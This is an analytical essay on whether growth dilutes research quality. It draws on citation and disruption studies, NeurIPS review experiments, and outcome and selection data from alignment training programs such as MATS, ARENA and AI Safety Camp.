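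Large fields also tend to be older, and an old field may have settled on its classics for good reasons. In their supplement, Chu and Evans compare each subject with itself over time and adjust for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, roughly a third of the headline gap between 0.25 and 0.74, so size still seems to matter, but much less than that gap implies.

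Experienced researchers changed their habits too. In electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper in the top 0.1% when the field was ten times larger. The size of the field when an author first published had far less influence than its current size. This finding is more hopeful than the history of physics, where habits from the boom outlasted the crowding. If crowding affects citation mostly while it lasts, splitting a field into smaller communities might undo some of the harm.

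### Measuring disruption, and arguing about it

Chu and Evans also found that papers in large fields were less disruptive. A disruptive paper, in this sense, leads later researchers to cite it without citing the work it built on. Let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

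disruption = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 20, the score is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. Scores run from −1, for a paper that people always cite together with its sources, to 1, for one that people always cite instead of its sources. The share of papers with a positive score was 49% in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, 27% in fields publishing 10,000 and 13% in fields publishing 100,000.

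Growth can also change how people work together, since newcomers may join existing teams or form small ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) compared teams of different sizes in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a preprint of a 2019 *Nature* article. They used more than 42 million papers, along with patents and software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5%. Small teams drew on older and less popular work. About two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared the same scientists' papers in small and large teams, so differences between the people who choose each team size don't fully explain it.

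The pattern held in 90% of disciplines but failed in computing and some engineering subjects, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. This exception may be the most important detail for alignment, since computing is the field closest to it. The data included only journal articles, so the exception could mean that computing is different or that its most important papers were missing.

The measure itself also has problems. Park and colleagues had used it to report that science had become less disruptive over several decades. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had hidden almost a million papers with a score of exactly 1. In a similar database where they could check, 97% of such papers had no recorded references. A paper with no references automatically scores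 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R are both zero. They then looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references that were missing from the database. Older records had more of these errors, and without the errors the decline in disruptiveness disappeared for papers but only shrank for patents.

Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that a significant decline remains even with the critics' data and statistical model, and that it is as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. The dispute also matters for crowding, because if small fields have worse records, lost references may explain some of the positive scores found for 49% of their papers. The results on citation shares are safer because they don't depend on the disruptiveness measure.

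In October 2026, Huang and Xie extended the argument to team size in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They point out that larger teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it will also cite something on the list, which lowers the paper's disruption score. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. They also proposed a new measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results, and this too rose with team size.

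Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that almost every paper counts as disruptive under the new measure. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. At most 100 later papers can cite both, so the paper's score against that reference is at least (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8, however closely the paper followed it. Most references have few citations, so high scores like this dominate the average. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that scored as building on earlier work on the old measure, 106 scored as disruptive on the new one. One of them repeated, in sodium, a discovery that another group had just made in rubidium.

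That is a serious objection to the new measure, but it doesn't fully re-establish the old finding. Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists and showed that large teams more often write papers that build strongly on earlier work, but they did not show that small teams more often write disruptive ones. This evidence is not a good basis for a funder to choose between large and small alignment teams.

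### Can peer review keep up?

Peer review is how most sciences try to keep quality up as they grow, and machine learning has put it under more strain than most. NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014. It has also twice measured how consistent its decisions are, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, give the results of both experiments:

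| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In 2021 the two NeurIPS committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, but only 99 papers were accepted by both. They agreed on most papers overall because they rejected so many of the same ones. The decisions were better than chance, but about half the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had run its review again.

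Since 2014 NeurIPS had recruited thousands of new reviewers, many of them presumably inexperienced, and its decisions had become no less consistent. This is some of the best evidence from any field against dilution, but the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate change. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, for example if reviewers share a preference for familiar methods, which is the kind of failure Chu and Evans worry about.

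Some of the inconsistency between the committees may be impossible to remove. When the organizers asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed with each other about a third of the time. Some of the committees' inconsistency came from the experiment itself, because authors often put more effort into answering the committee that seemed friendlier. But in other cases, one committee found a wrong proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

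Being more selective would not have helped, since the committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three. Reviewers can tell a good paper from a bad one more reliably than they can pick the best few from a good group. Fellowships that accept fewer than 3% of applicants face a similar problem, unless they have better information about people than reviewers have about papers.

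Submissions have kept rising. NeurIPS received 21,575 in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2021, and ICLR received about 19,500 for its 2026 conference. ICLR and ICML have responded by requiring authors to help with reviewing. This increases the number of reviewers as submissions grow, but doesn't ensure that those reviewers have experience.

Both experiments took place before chatbots could write a plausible review. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Detectors make mistakes and the company benefits from the publicity, but even half that figure would be a lot. The conference's rules required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for errors. Breaking these rules could get their papers rejected. In 2025, ICLR also used AI to send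 suggestions to a random sample of human reviewers, and 27% of those who received them revised their reviews.

Nobody has published a third two-committee experiment at NeurIPS to show how all this has affected its decisions. *The Review Lottery* (2026) may offer an easier way to find out. It uses ICLR's ordinary review records from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often two committees would disagree. With three reviewers per committee, its simulation matches the disagreement that NeurIPS measured in 2021. Organizers could use such estimates every year without asking anyone to write extra reviews.

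### From large fields to a small one

The peer-review results apply most directly to alignment, because many alignment papers go through these same conferences. They also mean that a few acceptances are weak evidence of a training program's quality. If two programs each submit 40 equally good papers and a quarter are accepted on average, one could easily have 13 acceptances and the other eight.

The studies of mentors should carry over fairly well too, because a mentor with twelve trainees has the same number of hours whether the field has 600 people or 600,000. But most trainees in those studies spent years with their mentors. A ten-week fellow has less time to recover from a few weeks of neglect, and loses less by leaving.

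The three main conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, which puts the subject near the small end of the range of field sizes Chu and Evans studied, where the most-cited papers are still replaced quickly. By their adjusted estimate, even a tenfold increase in papers would have only as much effect as 15 years of aging. But alignment researchers also have to keep up with machine learning as a whole, and the same conferences accepted roughly 12,000 papers in 2025. An unfamiliar idea about alignment may struggle for attention among those papers, even if everyone in the alignment field would have time to read it.

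A small field can also become conformist without a large number of new papers, if a few dozen mentors choose most of the newcomers' projects. Citation studies of fields with tens of thousands of authors provide little evidence about this risk. The risk grows if programs respond to a shortage of mentors by assigning more fellows to the same few mentors.

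## Records of alignment training programs

Alignment training programs differ mainly in the staff they need. An introductory course needs people who can lead a discussion, a bootcamp needs teaching assistants, and a research fellowship needs experienced researchers as mentors. A field short of mentors can therefore expand its courses and bootcamps quickly, but this helps only if fellowships and employers can take the people who finish them.

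### What each format costs in mentors' time

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs the best-known introductory courses, in which small groups read about AI safety and discuss it online with a facilitator. In summer 2023, MATS had its new fellows take one of these courses, Alignment 201, before they started research. MATS reported that about a quarter attended none of the four discussions and only 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told fellows not to prioritize the course. The next winter, MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions of AI strategy. More than half of the fellows wanted fewer discussions, one complained that they competed with project deadlines, and MATS decided to make them optional. Large classes had displaced open-ended discussion in postwar physics teaching, but the groups at MATS were small, and discussion gave way to project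 work.

ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London, teaches programming for alignment research. Participants work in pairs through exercises on topics such as analyzing a model's internals and testing what it can do. ARENA received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 course and made offers to 30 or 35 applicants (its report gives both numbers), or 5–6%. Twenty-six people finished. Four teaching assistants did most of the teaching, and researchers from places such as Google DeepMind gave talks. Participants estimated that the material would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn alone.

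Part-time programs use more junior mentors. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches mentors with people who do research remotely for three months. It offered about 80 projects in autumn 2025, when it expected to accept over 200 people, and more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Mentors give two to ten hours a week, and SPAR typically looks for mentors with the experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a former MATS fellow.

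A newcomer could therefore be mentoring at SPAR within a year or two. In the growth equation, if people became mentors after one year (D = 1) and each mentor trained one future mentor a year (c = 1), the number of mentors would grow by 76% a year. But those mentors would have had little time to develop research taste, and applicants prefer established ones. SPAR tells applicants that well-known mentors and organizations usually attract the most applications, and in autumn 2025 one project received 249 and another five. SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 20% of those who applied to three to five.

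AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams for a few months. In early 2024 it had 130 participants on 26 projects, an average of five per project.

Full-time fellowships take the most time from senior researchers. Anthropic runs one, and Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, runs another called Astra. The most detailed public records come from MATS. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, a fellow could expect to meet a mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages between meetings. Some mentors planned only a weekly group meeting, while fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small group that does theoretical work, often got two or three hours. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported two hours of contact a week and the average was three, or 20 to 30 hours over ten weeks.

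Mentors mostly take those hours from their own research. In the same cohort, 95% of mentors said that taking on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects, and 20% said it would have left less time for their other fellows. Many had hoped that fellows would advance their research agenda, but fewer found that this happened. But mentors also learn from mentoring, and one estimated that the program had made them able to supervise more people three to six months sooner.

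MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week, follow the projects and help when work stalls. The median mentor in winter 2023–24 credited them with four extra productive hours over the whole program, which is small compared with the time mentors spend on each fellow. Research managers may be more useful as people fellows can talk to about problems, because fellows are reluctant to admit problems to a mentor who will help decide whether they can stay on. Four in ten mentors thought their research manager would benefit from more research experience.

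Most of the cost comes after the main program. MATS gives more than 80% of fellows an extension of six to twelve months, with $15,680 a month for living expenses and computing. A nine-month extension therefore costs about $141,000, about five times the $27,000 that a summer 2026 fellow received for the main program. Extensions also require more supervision. With three cohorts of 120 fellows a year, and 80% of each staying on for nine months, about 80 people would be in the main program at any time and more than 200 would be on extensions.

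Extending four fellows in five also makes little use of what mentors have learned about them. The evidence from NIH supported extending only the most promising trainees. One MATS mentor does something similar. In winter 2023–24, this mentor trained 30 people remotely for about a month, then kept ten, based mainly on a short research project.

### Who pays

In 2023, lack of money limited MATS more than lack of mentors did. The program cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter cohort, which let it admit about 18 more people. In early 2024, AI Safety Camp warned that it would probably have to close and asked donors for as little as $21,000.

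MATS raised its total funding per fellow by 60% in late 2026. For its summer 2026 program, it advertised a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it offers $19,200 and $24,000. If that program also lasts twelve weeks, the stipend is back to $40 an hour. How fast the whole budget is growing also depends on how many fellows MATS admits.

The programs share some donors. MATS thanked Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others for their support in 2024. ARENA's main acknowledgment in 2026 was to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name. If Coefficient Giving cut back, people could lose both the ARENA bootcamp that prepares them for a fellowship and the MATS fellowship.

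### What became of the participants

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, and 78% of the 72 people who replied were working on alignment. That figure combines 49% who had a job or internship with 29% who were doing research independently. Independent researchers may do excellent work, but some are between jobs. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

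Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. The true share is presumably in between, since people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it.

MATS later wrote in an announcement for summer 2026 that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. By autumn 2026, its website put the share at 75% for everyone who graduated before 2026. The newer figure includes the 2025 cohorts, who have had less time to find jobs, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean later fellows were weaker. Neither statement gives the number of alumni MATS traced, and "safety or security" covers more than alignment.

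None of these surveys had a comparison group, but fellows' answers about what they would otherwise have done give a rough idea of the counterfactual effect. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, 24% said they would most likely have been doing alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said with one. If those 37% would have stayed in the field anyway, nobody else would have entered it, and 78% ended up in it, MATS would have added about 41 researchers for every 100 fellows. The real number could be lower, because some of the others would probably have found another way in, or higher, because people working alone often give up.

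A program can also help someone get a job without making them a better researcher. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a 2025 survey with 123 responses, at most about 28% of the people who had taken part in MATS by the end of that year. Explaining how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A better résumé or reference might get a good person hired sooner, but if the number of jobs is fixed, it mostly changes who gets them.

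New organizations are a more convincing benefit because they create jobs. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the London alignment group Apollo Research, says on the MATS website that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program, because the founders learned to trust one another there. If a few organizations account for most of MATS's value, as people who favor concentrating on exceptional researchers would expect, the share of alumni working in the field is a poor measure of the program's success.

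ARENA's record shows how easily a training program can get credit for outcomes it did not cause. Six of its 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when they finished in June 2026, but all six had received their offers before the course began. ARENA acknowledges this and attributes only two hiring processes, neither yet complete, to the course. Enjoyment ratings are also a poor measure of a course's effect on careers. The average was 9.7 out of 10 in ARENA's January–February course and 8.8 in the summer one, when participants commonly complained that the bedrooms had no air conditioning during a heatwave.

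Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is a more serious attempt to estimate a counterfactual effect. Arb, a research consultancy, looked up the publications of 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight whose careers had plausibly changed direction. From this, it estimated that 5 to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each.

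Arb had no comparison group either, and some of the eight might have published without the camp. AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned the study, and Arb disclosed that two of its directors had attended the camp. Arb's survey of participants is weaker evidence still, with 24 replies from 249 people. Four of the 24 called the camp pivotal, which is 17% of respondents but under 2% of everyone asked. Arb could not assess how good the new researchers were, so a low cost per researcher doesn't show that the camp is good value. The strict count came to only eight people in 101, though 66% of the same group had written something on AI or AI safety. An ordinary alumni survey would have reported a figure closer to 66%.

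MATS could build a proper comparison group from its waiting list. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put another 63 applicants on the list. Those 63 had also impressed at least one mentor, so they are much like the near-miss applicants in the NIH study. Following one cohort would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 22 percentage points in the share who become researchers. If waiting lists stay this long, combining a year's three cohorts would lower that threshold to 13 points, below the NIH program's 17-point effect on first jobs.

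### Did MATS get worse as it grew?

MATS has kept better records than most programs through several years of growth, so it is the best available test of whether growth dilutes quality. The series begins with MATS's *Summer 2022*, its first full-scale program:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 | 15% |
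| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 | 15% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | 5% |

The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. The last row understates mentors' workload, because many of them share fellows and some also supervise people on extensions. When MATS counted co-mentors as one, the median fellow in winter 2024–25 shared a mentor with two others, up from one other the summer before. Even so, MATS has not grown by giving each mentor a dozen people, so its record can't show what would happen to a program that did.

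MATS could add mentors because many people wanted to mentor. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors, and together they asked for 223 fellows when MATS had places for about 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who scored 7 out of 10 or higher, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select projects. One reader objected that outsiders can't judge the process unless MATS names the advisers.

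The chain could also pass on one group's research taste to a large part of the field. One interpretability mentor has supervised about 60 fellows, nearly a tenth of the 631 people who had taken part in MATS by September 2026.

Growth has also made the typical mentor less experienced. Five of the 15 mentors in summer 2023 were new to MATS, 16 were new the following winter, and most of the 100 in 2026 must have started since then. Alumni in the 2024 survey got the least from mentors who had little time or little mentoring experience, so if quality did fall as MATS grew, new mentors are a likely reason.

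The longest series of quality ratings comes from *MATS fellow selection* (May 2026), an unsigned set of 31 statistical analyses. It uses anonymized application data, so its author probably works with MATS, but there is no evidence that MATS endorses it. Its summaries contradict its tables in places, and the tables are more reliable.

Mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four cohorts, from summer 2024 to winter 2026. In winter 2023–24, when mentors answered a different set of four questions, the average was about 7.1. Ryan Kidd of MATS has written that mentors' ratings improved over time. These averages are compatible with a slight improvement and show no sign of a decline.

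The mentors' ratings are much weaker evidence than they look, partly because the program hardly grew during the four cohorts they cover. At least 72 fellows received ratings in winter 2024–25, 98 in summer 2025 and 86 in winter 2026. The jump to 120 fellows came afterwards, and mentors had not yet rated those fellows when the analysis appeared.

Mentors may also grade fellows against the rest of the current cohort, in which case the average rating would stay the same whether fellows got better or worse. Mentors have no fixed reference point, because few of them remember the 2022 fellows in detail and many never met them. The scale also has little room at the top. One mentor commented in 2023 that they gave 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. Mentors also choose their own fellows, so they are partly grading their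 own judgment.

The stable ratings are also puzzling because MATS was becoming much more selective, which should have raised the average quality of its fellows. Perhaps the fellows did get better and mentors raised their standards to match, or perhaps the extra applicants were weak and rejecting them didn't change the quality of those admitted.

The ratings can't show which abilities changed, either. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. A single underlying factor accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in the four scores, compared with about 25% if they were unrelated. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between any two scores.

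Good researchers may be good at all four things. The scores may also reflect the halo effect, in which people tend to let a strong overall impression of someone influence every specific judgment. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments may give a high mark for knowledge of AI safety without having tested it. Ratings could then stay flat even if fellows had come to understand less about AI risk, as Kidd's critic claimed. None of the four scores measures research taste directly, although mentors rated taste in winter 2023–24 and gave it an average of 7.2.

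A second measure of the same fellows correlates only weakly with the first. Partway through the program, each fellow writes a research plan that explains which risk the work addresses and how it would help, and reviewers grade it. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those grades with mentors' ratings and finds correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The correlations with later publications are all close to zero. The plans and the ratings may measure different abilities, since a fellow can explain a problem well and then run poor experiments. Alternatively, one of the measures may be mostly noise. Either way, neither measure alone is enough to identify the best fellows.

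The publication records are slightly more encouraging. MATS counted 446 participants and more than 150 papers around the end of 2025, and 631 participants and more than 220 papers by September 2026. That is about one paper for every three participants at both dates, even though many of the newest participants had had little time to publish. But some of the new papers came from earlier participants, and better AI tools may have made papers quicker to write.

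### Can a program pick the right applicants?

The selection formula needs a figure for predictive validity, and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* is the closest thing to a direct measurement for alignment. It uses information from applications, such as education, coding scores and reviewers' marks, to predict how mentors later rated each fellow:

| Cohort | Fellows in the analysis | Variation in ratings explained |
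|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 26% |

The square root of the share of variation explained is a correlation, so these figures correspond to correlations of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. The last two are close to the 0.5 assumed in the earlier examples, but this is partly luck, because a regression with only about 60 fellows and up to nine characteristics will explain something like 15% of the variation even if none of the characteristics matters. After the usual correction for this, the shares of variation explained fall to roughly zero, a quarter and an eighth.

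Range restriction has the opposite effect. MATS only learns how the people it admitted turned out, and they all had strong applications. When everyone in a group has a similar score, differences in score can't explain much of the variation in how they perform.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that a score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and that a program admits the top 5% by score. The spread of scores among those admitted is only 37% of the spread in the whole pool. Writing s for that ratio and r for the correlation among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is

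r·s/√(1 − r² + r²·s²)

With r = 0.5 and s = 0.37, the correlation among fellows is 0.21. The score would explain 25% of the variation in performance among applicants but about 4% among fellows, so an evaluator who saw only the fellows might call it useless.

MATS has used a commercial programming test, CodeSignal, to screen applicants. If we pick one admitted and one rejected applicant at random, the admitted one has the higher coding score 70 to 78% of the time. Among fellows, however, the score had a correlation of about zero with mentors' ratings in three cohorts. This second result is hard to interpret. *MATS fellow selection* recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

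The data don't fully support that recommendation. Besides range restriction, the scores have a ceiling. In winter 2023–24, 40% of the accepted fellows had a perfect score, so the test could not distinguish between them. A mentor who accepts someone with a mediocre coding score has also usually seen something else, such as an impressive paper. Fellows with low scores are therefore likely to be unusually strong in other ways, which can cancel out a real advantage from programming skill. The zero correlation shows that MATS can't rank its fellows by coding score, not that it could admit people who can't program.

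Kidd pointed to fellows' improving coding scores as a sign that MATS was attracting better people. If those scores are unrelated to how mentors rate fellows, the increase may be weak evidence that quality has risen.

MATS has also started testing research taste at admission. In summer 2026, applicants to many of its experimental projects took a written exercise in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it. Of those whose answers exceeded expectations, 47% appeared on at least one mentor's list of preferred applicants, compared with 12% of those whose answers fell below them.

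The test predicted mentors' choices about as well as a combined score for research experience, technical skill and soft skills. It had almost no correlation with that score (0.03), so it seems to measure something different and could be valuable alongside it. If two uncorrelated scores each have a predictive validity of 0.3, their sum has a validity of 0.42. For a program that accepts 5% of applicants, using both scores instead of one would raise the average fellow from 0.62 to 0.87 standard deviations above the applicant mean, about as much as the program would lose by tripling its intake.

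Nobody knows yet whether the test predicts how well fellows perform, because the analysis compares scores only with mentors' choices. Mentors who asked applicants to take the test probably saw the results, so the scores may have influenced the choices they appear to predict. Each research group could choose whether to use the test, and the people who took it already had stronger applications. Reviewers flagged 24 of the 393 for misusing AI tools, and these 24 scored as well on average as the top group. A written test of judgment will lose its value if applicants can have an AI model take it for them without reviewers noticing.

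MATS now gives applicants to its experimental track standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill before mentors review their applications. It could test how well the taste scores predict ratings a year later by hiding the scores from some mentors. It could also reduce range restriction by deliberately admitting a few applicants with middling scores. These places would cost as much as any others, but without some of them the program can't find out whether its cutoff is in the right place.

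### A better test of dilution

The main fault in the existing ratings is that different people judged each cohort at different times, with no common standard. For a better test, MATS could remove names and dates from the final reports of its early and recent cohorts, shuffle them, and have the same experienced researchers grade them without knowing which were which. Several researchers would grade each report, and none would have supervised any of the fellows. If they gave the recent projects lower marks, a shift in standards could not be the reason.

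Removing the date from a report is hard because other details, such as a mention of a 2023 language model, can reveal it. Editors could replace model names with neutral labels and cut references to recent papers, but graders would still recognize some of the work. After grading each report, graders could guess its year, so that the organizers could check whether the results depend on the reports whose dates were obvious.

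Graders would need to score the choice of problem separately from the execution, and a halo effect could still let one score influence the other. To prevent that, some graders could read only a one-page statement of the question, written before the fellow had results, while others read the methods and findings. Graders would also have to judge each question by what researchers knew when the fellow chose it. Otherwise, early projects would look misguided merely because the field has moved on.

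AI tools complicate the comparison further. A fellow in 2026 could have an AI model do much of the coding, so a recent project might be more polished even if the fellow was no better a researcher. The marks for choosing a problem would be more informative than the marks for execution, though AI can help choose problems too.

The test would also need many projects. Comparing all 63 fellows from winter 2023–24 with all 120 from summer 2026 would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations or larger. By the selection formula, more than tripling a program's intake from the same pool might lower the average by only 0.25 standard deviations. Detecting a change that small would take about 250 projects from each period if grading were perfectly accurate, and 500 from each if half of the variation in grades were noise. MATS has had only 631 participants, so it could barely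 reach 250 per period by comparing its first several cohorts with its most recent ones, and it could not reach 500.

Moderate dilution could therefore go undetected even in a well-designed study of the best-documented program. Combining projects from several programs would help, as would a longer follow-up. Five years after a cohort finishes, MATS could count how many of its fellows supervise others and how many have started a line of research that others took up. Those counts would come too late to guide admissions in 2027, but they would measure research taste more directly than a mentor's score after ten weeks.

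## What hiring managers and researchers report

It takes years to find out how many fellows go on to lead research, but the people who hire and supervise newcomers already have opinions about what the field lacks. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they need. Most of the interviews were about technical AI safety, and some covered governance.

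### Too few people to supervise newcomers

Interviewees told Teichman that plenty of talented juniors want to enter the field, but organizations have too few senior people to supervise them. This limits hiring even when they can afford more staff. Some larger organizations had senior people with time to supervise, but couldn't get approval to hire.

Most organizations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision and can contribute at once. That makes sense for each organization, but it leaves others to train juniors. An organization that does train them bears the whole burden and may lose them to one that doesn't.

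A bad hire uses up scarce supervision, so employers want strong evidence about a candidate. They most trust their own experience of working with someone, then recommendations from colleagues whose standards they know. Ordinary academic references help little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships have become important for hiring partly because a mentor watches each fellow work for months.

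Relying on known colleagues shuts out good researchers who know nobody in the field, and it could narrow the field's research taste if people mostly recommend others who think like them.

Teichman calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Someone who can keep a project to a manageable size and set priorities needs much less supervision, so the shortage of taste and the shortage of supervisors are partly the same problem.

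Fellowships can't prepare people for every job. The leading AI companies separate safety research from the work of building safety methods into products. Engineers who do the product work have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and nobody outside the companies can practice this. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers.

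### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MATS had done a similar study in early 2024, with 31 interviews. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams and Jones, 2024) sorted researchers into three types, and Teichman used the same types:

| Type | Main strength | How they develop | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Creates new research agendas by linking theory and experiments | Long study and debate with other researchers | Low, though higher at universities | Most technical organizations expected it to rise within two years |
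| Iterator | Runs many experiments quickly on an existing agenda | Technical work, then practice in the field | Highest at AI companies and the smallest organizations | Still high, but likely to fall as AI runs more experiments |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and explains the work | Management experience in any field | Highest at organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Rising |

In 2024, a typical research leader wanted about 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. One contributor to the study estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten more researchers, and that each research agenda could absorb over 100 iterators if it had enough managers and, less importantly, enough money. Anthropic's interpretability team, quoted in one reply, considered managers its most important hires because growth would probably depend on management capacity.

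This is fairly good news, because managers are easier to find than researchers with taste. The 2024 study found that organizations often hired amplifiers successfully from outside the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers are the "low hanging fruit" of field-building. But, as the laser study suggested, a manager who has never done research probably can't teach juniors which problems to choose.

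The field may need more connectors even though organizations report low demand for them. Most small organizations exist to pursue their founder's idea, so they want people to help with it and have little use for rival ideas. A reader of the 2024 study said that asking organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. One connector with a good agenda can create work for dozens of iterators. Teichman thinks training people to set agendas may be worth more than training them to work on existing ones.

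A wider objection to using employers' wishes as a guide is that the field may be working on the wrong problems, in which case a program that supplies exactly the people employers ask for will help the field keep working on them.

### How far to trust the interviews

The two studies can't establish a trend, because the interviewers and the mix of organizations changed. The 2024 team tested the common claim that a lack of research leaders holds AI safety back, and found it only partly true, mostly at mid-sized organizations. The main finding in late 2025 was a lack of senior people. The influx of junior applicants may have made the shortage worse, or Teichman may have talked to different kinds of organizations.

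The forecasts are even less reliable. In 2024, interviewees disagreed about which types the field would need in future. When a reader asked how well the earlier study had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked, but that the three types still seemed to fit and the emphasis was shifting toward connectors.

Both studies summarize impressions rather than survey results. They seldom report how many people held an opinion, so "organizations want" could mean 20 interviewees or five. MATS also has an interest in the results because donors fund it to train researchers. The 2025 study concludes that fellowships are crucial for hiring and ends with a request for donations. Other findings are more believable because they are less convenient for MATS. Interviewees said that three-month fellowships are often too short to show who can work independently, and they expected to need fewer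 people for junior technical work.

An April 2026 review of talent constraints in AI safety reached much the same conclusion about senior researchers and identified other shortages. Research managers and experienced heads of operations seemed particularly hard to find. Heads of operations run an organization's hiring, finances and legal work, and without one it may be unable to grow. Only 30 to 60 grantmakers were distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they were missing promising projects for lack of time. But the review drew heavily on MATS and Kidd for everything except grantmaking, so it does not independently confirm Teichman's findings.

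Many experienced people want to join the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with established professionals who were making serious efforts to enter it. The field is short of people with both experience and a good knowledge of AI safety. According to the 2026 review, organizations hiring for senior operations posts often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who care less about the mission.

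### Longer trials, shorter trials and better references

Two of the six proposals Teichman collected from interviewees seem to conflict. Some organizations wanted to observe candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship before hiring them. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four to five times as many people.

Suppose an organization wants ten people and can give 100 candidates a three-month trial, with a correlation of 0.7 between its assessment and later performance. By the selection formula, the ten it picks will average 1.23 standard deviations above the typical candidate. With the same resources, it could give 450 people a four-week trial. If the extra candidates are equally good, the shorter trial does better as long as its correlation with performance is above about 0.52.

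Four weeks may well be enough to judge how fast someone codes and runs experiments, but it is very little time to see whether they choose good problems. Short trials therefore suit jobs on an existing research agenda, and longer ones suit people who will have to set their own.

Another proposal was for mentors to give every departing fellow a standardized evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers already trust known mentors, so this could help fellows whose mentors have few contacts. But mentors' ratings at MATS seem to depend largely on one overall impression, and mentors will be tempted to exaggerate once a score can decide whether their fellow gets a job. Employers would need to know how each mentor's earlier fellows turned out.

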